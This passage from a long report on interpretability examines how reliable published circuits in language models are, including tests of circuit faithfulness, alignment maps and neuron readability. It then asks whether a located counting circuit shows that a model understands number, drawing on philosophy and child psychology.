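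Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this problem, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token goes through it. The main interventions on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and on months in Llama-3.1-8B both altered the residual stream. A similar result from patching inside an MLP block would need to be compared with the effect of patching the whole block.

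### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Distributed alignment search normally looks for straight directions, but a more flexible search could also find variables that a network encodes in more complicated ways. The flexible search uses an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in a proposed algorithm. Researchers swap those coordinates between two runs, translate the result back into a network state, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

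Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, passing this test is no evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few further conditions, mainly that each input produces a distinct state in every layer and that every answer can be reached from some state in every layer. This is possible because a sufficiently flexible map can do the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can identify the input from the state, work out any variable in the algorithm, and then choose a state that makes the network produce the predicted answer.

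The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tried to learn one on the John-and-Mary task. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with a single variable, the order of the names. A flexible map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with every model before training, when the weights were still random. It also aligned the algorithm well with the two smallest models after training, although neither had learned the task.

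With linear maps, the alignment in the largest model improved as the model learned the task, and approached perfection only after full training. A linear map can therefore fail, which makes its success informative. But a search limited to linear maps will miss a variable that the model encodes in a way no linear map can isolate, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Curved representations of counts are not necessarily a problem for linear maps. Gurnee and colleagues could move Claude's character count along its curve by changing six linear directions that together contain the curve.

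Features found in a trained model need to be compared with features found in an untrained one. Sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking features even in transformers with random weights, perhaps because text is structured and random layers preserve much of that structure. Common summary scores often fail to distinguish these features from ones that reflect what a model has learned. The features for character counts in Claude are more convincing because changing the count they represent changed where the model broke the line.

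### How published circuits fare in formal tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual requirements for a circuit into three statistical tests. A circuit matches the model if each outperforms the other about equally often. It contains everything relevant if, after it is removed, the remaining network's performance is unrelated to the full model's. It has no superfluous connections if removing any one of them does more damage than removing a random connection that the researchers added.

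Two circuits that other researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. The table shows the results for four circuits found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Contains everything relevant | No superfluous connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated text (toy model) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completing Python documentation (toy model) | No | No | Yes |
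| John and Mary (GPT-2 Small) | No | No | No |
| Greater than (GPT-2 Small) | No | No | No |

Removing about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the John-and-Mary circuit, barely changed how closely each circuit matched the model. Wang and colleagues had found no unnecessary parts in the John-and-Mary circuit, but they tested whole attention heads, and a useful head can still have connections that the circuit doesn't need.

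The tests are strict because a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails them. By a more lenient standard, both GPT-2 circuits did well, following the model more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are far from random, though not ideal. The proposed boundaries of a circuit are therefore less certain than the claim that its main parts matter.

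A circuit's score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that every such test involves, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, and what to replace them with. It compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made the same set of choices.

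Two tests that look equivalent can give different results. Researchers can run the original prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with states from an altered prompt, or they can run the altered prompt and restore only the circuit's original states. In the second test, the restored information can also travel through connections outside the circuit, which may make the circuit look more complete than it is. Miller and colleagues found that such details often change faithfulness scores considerably. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit therefore applies to one kind of ablation, and comparing it with a percentage from another study could be misleading.

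### Evidence that circuits are not arbitrary

Different methods largely agree about where the circuit for the John-and-Mary task is, which suggests that the circuit isn't just a product of the method. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that signal which name to avoid. Wu and colleagues later searched for the signal with distributed alignment search, and found that it emerges mainly in the attention heads of the same layer. Leaving out either of two heads that Wang and colleagues had named did the most damage. However, those two heads alone reproduced the expected answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 70% for the full residual stream, so the signal seems to be spread over more heads than the original circuit suggests.

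Mechanisms can also persist as a network trains or grows. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, increasingly simple alignment maps sufficed as training progressed, which suggests that the model came to represent the order of the names more cleanly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire trained versions of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that varied 300-fold in size. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that their neurons were readable at every size but more specialised in larger networks. A small network might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one might have several neurons for particular kinds of car.

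For counting, the best evidence of this kind is that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B both use the method of aligning two curves. As with the networks that do modular addition, the models share a method rather than a particular set of parts. No comparable study has followed a counting circuit through the training of a large language model.

### Neurons or learned features?

Researchers also disagree about which units a circuit should consist of. Single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. Many researchers therefore began training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts into learned features. This adds ambiguity, because the features depend on the second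 model as well as the network. Barez and colleagues list instability among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, since retraining one from a different random start can give different features.

In 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons themselves are more readable than the field had assumed. Arora and colleagues, who traced the Dallas question through Llama's neurons, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study from November, examined Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report three main results:

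- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single computational role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.
- Short descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.

The descriptions also helped reconstruct what neurons do. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair.

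Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. For example, *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. In the new account, a neuron acquires extra meanings by extending an existing one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of another Qwen model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

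Readable neurons would make circuits easier to check, since everyone who studies the model has the same neurons, but more than one explanation could still fit. Every neuron in the XOR example was simple and still had two consistent interpretations. Describing each neuron separately also does not show what a group of them does. The circles that Llama uses to add appear only when researchers consider its 28 addition neurons together. Counting also depends heavily on attention heads, which these neuron studies do not describe.

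Goodfire's figures average prediction error over ordinary text, so a small increase could hide a large one on the few tokens that depend on a count. Claude also distinguishes neighbouring character counts by the relative strength of overlapping features, so weak activations may matter more for counting than for recognising a topic. Researchers could check this by switching off the weak activations while a model breaks lines or counts a list.

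Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. This is compatible with Goodfire's results, because a researcher could know what most neurons respond to and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

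## Does a located circuit show that a model understands a concept?

Suppose researchers found a circuit for counting that passed every test and had no serious rival. It would still be an open question whether the model understands number. The case for saying that it does has four premises:

1. Some of the model's internal states track a quantity, such as the number of items in a list.
2. Those states cause the model's behaviour.
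3. A state that tracks a quantity and causes behaviour in this way represents the quantity.
4. A system that represents quantities and can put the representations to general use has the concept of number.

Experiments can show that a model's internal state tracks a quantity, affects the output and has many uses. Whether that is enough for the model to represent a number or have a concept is a philosophical question.

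### Tracking a quantity and acting on it

An observer can sometimes recover a quantity from a system that does not use it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model with no variable for jet streams. A classifier with the right background knowledge could still find jet streams in the simulation, but nobody would say that the climate model understands them. Similarly, a probe might recover a count from a language model that does not use it.

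Their reply draws on Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on move records from the board game Othello. The model never saw the board or the rules. Discs change colour during play, so the move that filled a square doesn't reveal whose disc is there later. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but probes for "mine" and "yours" read the whole board almost perfectly. Beckmann and Queloz take this simple format as a sign that the model organises its own states around the board. They also found that the probes' directions for the 64 squares form a rough grid, though they acknowledge that probing may produce some of this structure.

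This reply works less well for counting, because counts often lie along curves and probes for them are often inexact. Better evidence comes from texts in which count and length vary independently, such as Garcia's passages about animals and Dai and Fan's mixed lists. Those results support the claim that some states track a count, at least approximately.

Researchers showed that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by changing the state of a square in it. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Replacing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and transplanting running counts in Qwen2.5 had similar effects. But a state may control the output on some inputs but not others. Towards the end of a game, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its board representation, and the researchers suggested that simpler rules of thumb took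 over. Similarly, a circuit that explains a model's answers for lists of five items may explain little about its answers for lists of fifty.

### When does a state represent something?

In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, which switches on the heating. The strip tracks the temperature and causes the thermostat's behaviour, so the third premise implies that the strip represents temperature. Many people think this makes the standard for representation too easy to meet.

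The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter test in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). To represent a property, a state must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Misrepresentation plausibly occurred in Claude when "@@" changed where the model predicted a line break, although the line's length stayed the same.

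*Representation in large language models* objects to two parts of this test. First, Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a state could represent a count for line-breaking without representing it in general, which limits what the representation can explain. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation condition, because the fact that a state represents or misrepresents something doesn't by itself explain the system's behaviour.

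What a state represents depends on what its job is, so counting studies have to establish that job before they can say that the state misrepresents something. Suppose a state stands for 6 after the list "[pear, plum, fig, lime, date]". It is wrong if its job is to count the five fruits, but right if its job is to count punctuation marks, because the list has four commas and two brackets.

Beckmann and Queloz cite an answer from the philosophers Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives states a function by selecting them for their effects. On this view, the state used for line-breaking fairly clearly represents a count of characters, because fixed-width text breaks after a certain number of characters and a state that tracked tokens would have produced worse predictions. The answer is less clear for lists, because items and separators usually occur together in ordinary text. Training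 may therefore never have favoured tracking one over the other, and there may be no fact about which of the two the state represents.

The thermostat may pass these tests too, since its makers designed the strip to track temperature and it can fail to do so. If so, representing a quantity is fairly easy, and getting from there to having a concept is harder.

### From a representation to a concept

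Many animals, from fish to primates, can tell larger groups from smaller ones. They are more precise with small numbers, and researchers have not found exact representations of numbers above three in wild animals. An animal can therefore represent quantity and act on it without having the concept of an exact number such as seven.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition for conceptual thought known as the generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, if you can think that there are five plums and eight figs, you can also think that there are eight plums and five figs.

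Evans held that this condition applies to thought but not to all information processing in the brain. The brain uses the speed of sound and the distance between the ears to locate a sound, but this process need not be able to represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees. The character count in Claude may be similar. It helps the model break lines and seems to affect comparisons of text length, but nobody has shown that the same states can be used to count fruit.

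Llama-3.1-8B comes closer to meeting the condition when it adds, since researchers could move a sum between written arithmetic and questions about months. Comparisons between different kinds of things also provide some evidence. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, two collections have the same number of members exactly when the members can pair off with none left over. The model in the Go-board study showed a related ability when it matched stones in a picture with characters in a text. It performed well above chance but far from perfectly, which suggests a shared but inexact measure of quantity.

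Exact counting in language models depends heavily on format, even on the choice of separator, which is evidence against general use of the concept. Someone who thinks the model has the concept can reply that people don't meet the generality constraint perfectly either. If meeting the constraint is a matter of degree, each new use of the same internal state strengthens the case for a concept, and no single experiment can settle the question.

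### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When Anthropic held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
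- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised cases with a compact procedure. Their main example is the small network that learned to add modulo 113 by using angles on circles.

A running count that rises with each item fits the second kind of understanding, because the model updates a record of what it has read. A general rule of adding one would fit the third kind, principled understanding, but a finite series of learned states would explain most of the same results. The evidence for principled understanding is therefore much better for modular addition, where researchers recovered the procedure the model uses.

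That network also shows how limited this kind of understanding can be, since it can add modulo 113 but cannot count the plums in a bowl. Beckmann and Queloz would call its understanding crystallised, meaning that it was fixed during training. Fluid understanding, by contrast, is the ability to find a principle in an unfamiliar problem. Claiming only crystallised understanding is more defensible, but it also means that "understanding" implies less here than it does when a teacher says that a pupil understands addition.

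Beckmann and Queloz add that useful circuits operate alongside many cruder mechanisms. Researchers who studied syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) found a circuit that processes logical form, but mechanisms that respond to content could override it. Models were more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one with absurd premises.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, develop this point into a new account of understanding. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. The members leave notes for their successors, some expert and some poor, but the jury delivers a single verdict. A person who explains something well can usually use it, but the same inference is risky for language models because different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the use.

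In their account, understanding requires a sound circuit that the model uses reliably and correctly, and that controls the output. Finding a sound circuit establishes only the first of these conditions. GPT-2 also uses its "greater than" circuit when a sentence calls for an earlier year, so it does not always use the circuit correctly. Llama can correctly add the numbers in a question about months and still name the wrong month, and in those cases the correct sum does not control the answer.

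Some critics would rather speak only of pattern-matching than of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor who uses a model for a diagnosis must know whether it matches patterns that reflect the causes of the disease or only superficial ones. They think anyone who draws this distinction has brought back the concept of understanding under another name. This is a good reason to want such a concept, but it doesn't show that functional understanding is the only kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but says they lack human-like understanding based on experience. Finding a circuit for counting would not settle whether understanding requires more than the functional kind.

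### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model can explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this problem after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

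Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that only someone with the correct interpretation would get entirely right. For every interpretation *f* that a human might hold,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

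A person who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a short test can reveal the error. The test is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A model has potemkin understanding if it correctly answers every question on such a test, known as the keystone questions, but misinterprets the concept.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, which gives a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

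They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify it as one or the other. The average inconsistency score was 0.22 on the same scale, so about 11% of the classifications contradicted what the model had been asked to produce. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.03 to 0.64.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that the study has no human baseline, and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects to doubling the error rates, and halves all the scores to undo this. But Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only scores for tasks where guessing is right half the time, so the 40% failure rate for producing examples shouldn't be halved.

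Children's counting supports the objection about human tests. In experiments published in 1990, the psychologist Karen Wynn found that many two- and three-year-olds could count a row of toys but grabbed a handful when she asked for a particular number. Even in people, then, counting a row correctly doesn't show an understanding of what number words mean. Psychologists had to compare different tasks to discover this, and researchers must do the same with models.

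Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept, but their experiments examine only outputs. A single good representation that the model uses unreliably could produce the same contradictions. GPT-4o recognised that its own rhyme had failed, which fits this alternative. To test it, researchers would need to find the internal states that represent rhyme and check whether they affect both how the model writes rhymes and how it judges them.

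The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, but related failures persist in newer ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept definitions that the researchers had falsified. In 78 cases, both models that reason before answering accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. Sometimes the reasoning filled in the missing part of the definition, and sometimes the problem appeared in the reasoning but the model accepted the definition anyway. Some of the changes would be hard for people to spot too, according to the paper.

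### One concept or several copies?

A model might count apples with one mechanism and bricks with another. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* to explain what they call a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the model learns separate versions of the same ability, and entangled because the kind of object interferes with the counting. In such a model, a circuit for counting apples would not represent number in general.

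Their main experiment compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The researchers trained the second, which has the same design, to reproduce that picture. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors.

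The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently. Most neurons in the Picbreeder network respond in symmetrical patterns, and some correspond to the eyes or the mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the output, and changing any weight produces only meaningless distortions of the picture.

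Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the second network might be equally orderly at the level of combinations of neurons rather than single ones. They examined the main directions of variation in its activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. The second network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations.

This is good evidence that identical behaviour can come from different representations, but each network learned only one picture. Picbreeder's users had also found symmetrical patterns and a face long before they found the skull, so the first network could build on them. A language model learns from a very wide range of text, which might force it to reuse its mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible but warn that more data might instead produce more fragments that together give better results.

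Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms. But a single adding mechanism would produce the same result if the model extracted the animal quantities less reliably. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they argue that success doesn't rule out fractured representations. Outputs alone can't test their hypothesis if correct answers don't count as evidence against it.

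Interventions can test whether a model reuses the same mechanism across different cases. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes representations that merely give the same outputs in ordinary use from those that also respond the same way when researchers change them. Some interventions suggest that language models reuse mechanisms. Hasani and colleagues could change a model's count of animals with a direction calculated from lists of fruit, and Llama uses many of the same neurons for written sums and for months. But Gemma 3 27B used different features for different symbols and separators, which suggests separate mechanisms.

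Kumar and colleagues also cite the rules of thumb that models use for arithmetic as evidence of fracture. But neurons that each follow a simple rule can together form an orderly structure, as Llama's addition neurons do by forming circles. A collection of special cases is fractured only if the cases don't work together in this way.

Gradient descent may not always produce fractured representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97, and trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the transformer's internal states. They rewarded the transformer for having states that the second network could reconstruct easily. Adding this reward to the usual penalty on large weights cut the number of training steps the transformer needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12, not counting the second network's own steps.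 The faster learning fits the idea that regular representations help a network generalise, but the experiment does not show how fractured the representations of large language models are.

### Five principles of counting

Psychologists have more specific criteria for counting. In *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel described five principles that competent counting follows. The tags a person assigns to items need not be spoken number words, so a model's internal states could also qualify. The table applies the principles to the experiments on language models. The verdicts are this report's judgements, not findings from those studies.

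| Principle | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Each item gets exactly one tag | Met on short, regular lists; fails on many others |
| Stable order | The tags always come in the same order | Met within the tested range |
| Cardinality | The last tag gives the number of items | Partly met |
| Abstraction | The same procedure works for any collection | Partly met |
| Order irrelevance | Counting the items in another order gives the same total | Largely untested |

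In one-to-one counting, each item gets exactly one tag. The running count in Qwen2.5 7B rose by one at each identical fruit, and masking each Go stone lowered the small model's answer by one, so each item seems to have contributed once. But repeated commas made Qwen miscount, which should not happen in a system that gives each fruit one tag.

The clearest success is on **stable order**, the principle that number words follow a fixed order. The states for one to nine appeared in the right order, and Qwen usually continued from a transplanted count. However, this is also the easiest principle to satisfy by learning a sequence.

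**Cardinality.** Qwen's answer often depended on the running count. However, when Hasani and colleagues gave the last item a lower count than the items before it, the model tended to report the highest count in the list. Someone following the cardinal principle would report the last count. The two rules give the same answer for ordinary lists, so the model may have learned to report the highest count instead of learning the cardinal principle. Chang and Bisk found a clearer gap between order and cardinality in one experiment, where small transformers knew the order of number words that they could not apply to sets.

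The transfer from fruits to animals supports the abstraction principle, and the large differences between symbols and separators count against it. However, a model could have a general counter but be worse at picking out some kinds of item, in which case the failure would lie in applying the principle, not in the counter.

**Order irrelevance.** When Venkatesh moved one banana through a list of nine apples, Qwen2.5-3B's answer sometimes changed, although the number of apples stayed the same. This hints at a failure, but the evidence comes from one small model and one set of words. Gelman and Gallistel tested children by asking them to count a row while making a particular object "number one". Researchers could similarly ask a model to start at the third fruit, count to the end, and then count the first two. They could then check whether an internal count follows the new order or still runs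 from left to right.

The principles describe competent counting but don't explain how anyone acquires it. Psychologists disagree about whether children have the principles before they learn to count or work them out through practice. Learning the principles from text would not by itself rule out a model as a competent counter, but the model would have to apply them more consistently than the tested models do.

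### What a wrong count shows

It is equally unsafe to infer from a wrong count that a model generally lacks understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and AI systems have since proved major theorems. Yet models still lose count of a few hundred identical letters, which, unlike the steps of a proof, have nothing to mark the model's place.

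Tests of other abilities show why it matters where a failure occurs. In one test that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the person believes is inside. When a researcher made the bag in the story transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to see that the person would know about the popcorn. Other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the person could see, so the model had mainly failed to work out that the popcorn was visible, rather than failed to reason about beliefs.

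In a similar case, the "reversal curse", models that learn from training text that A is B often can't answer that B is A. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can easily reverse the statement when it is in the prompt. The failure therefore comes from how training stores facts, not from an inability to grasp that the relation works both ways.

Counting errors may also occur because a model fails to separate the items, loses its place, or has a usable count that doesn't reach the output. Three of the models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested were almost always right when they wrote the items out first, so their mistakes in direct answers don't show that they can't connect a set with a number word. The evidence for a missing concept would be stronger if a model listed five fruits correctly, verified that none was missing or repeated, and still could not give the total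 as five. If this also happened with other small collections and other ways of asking, a missing concept would be a much better explanation than a lost count.
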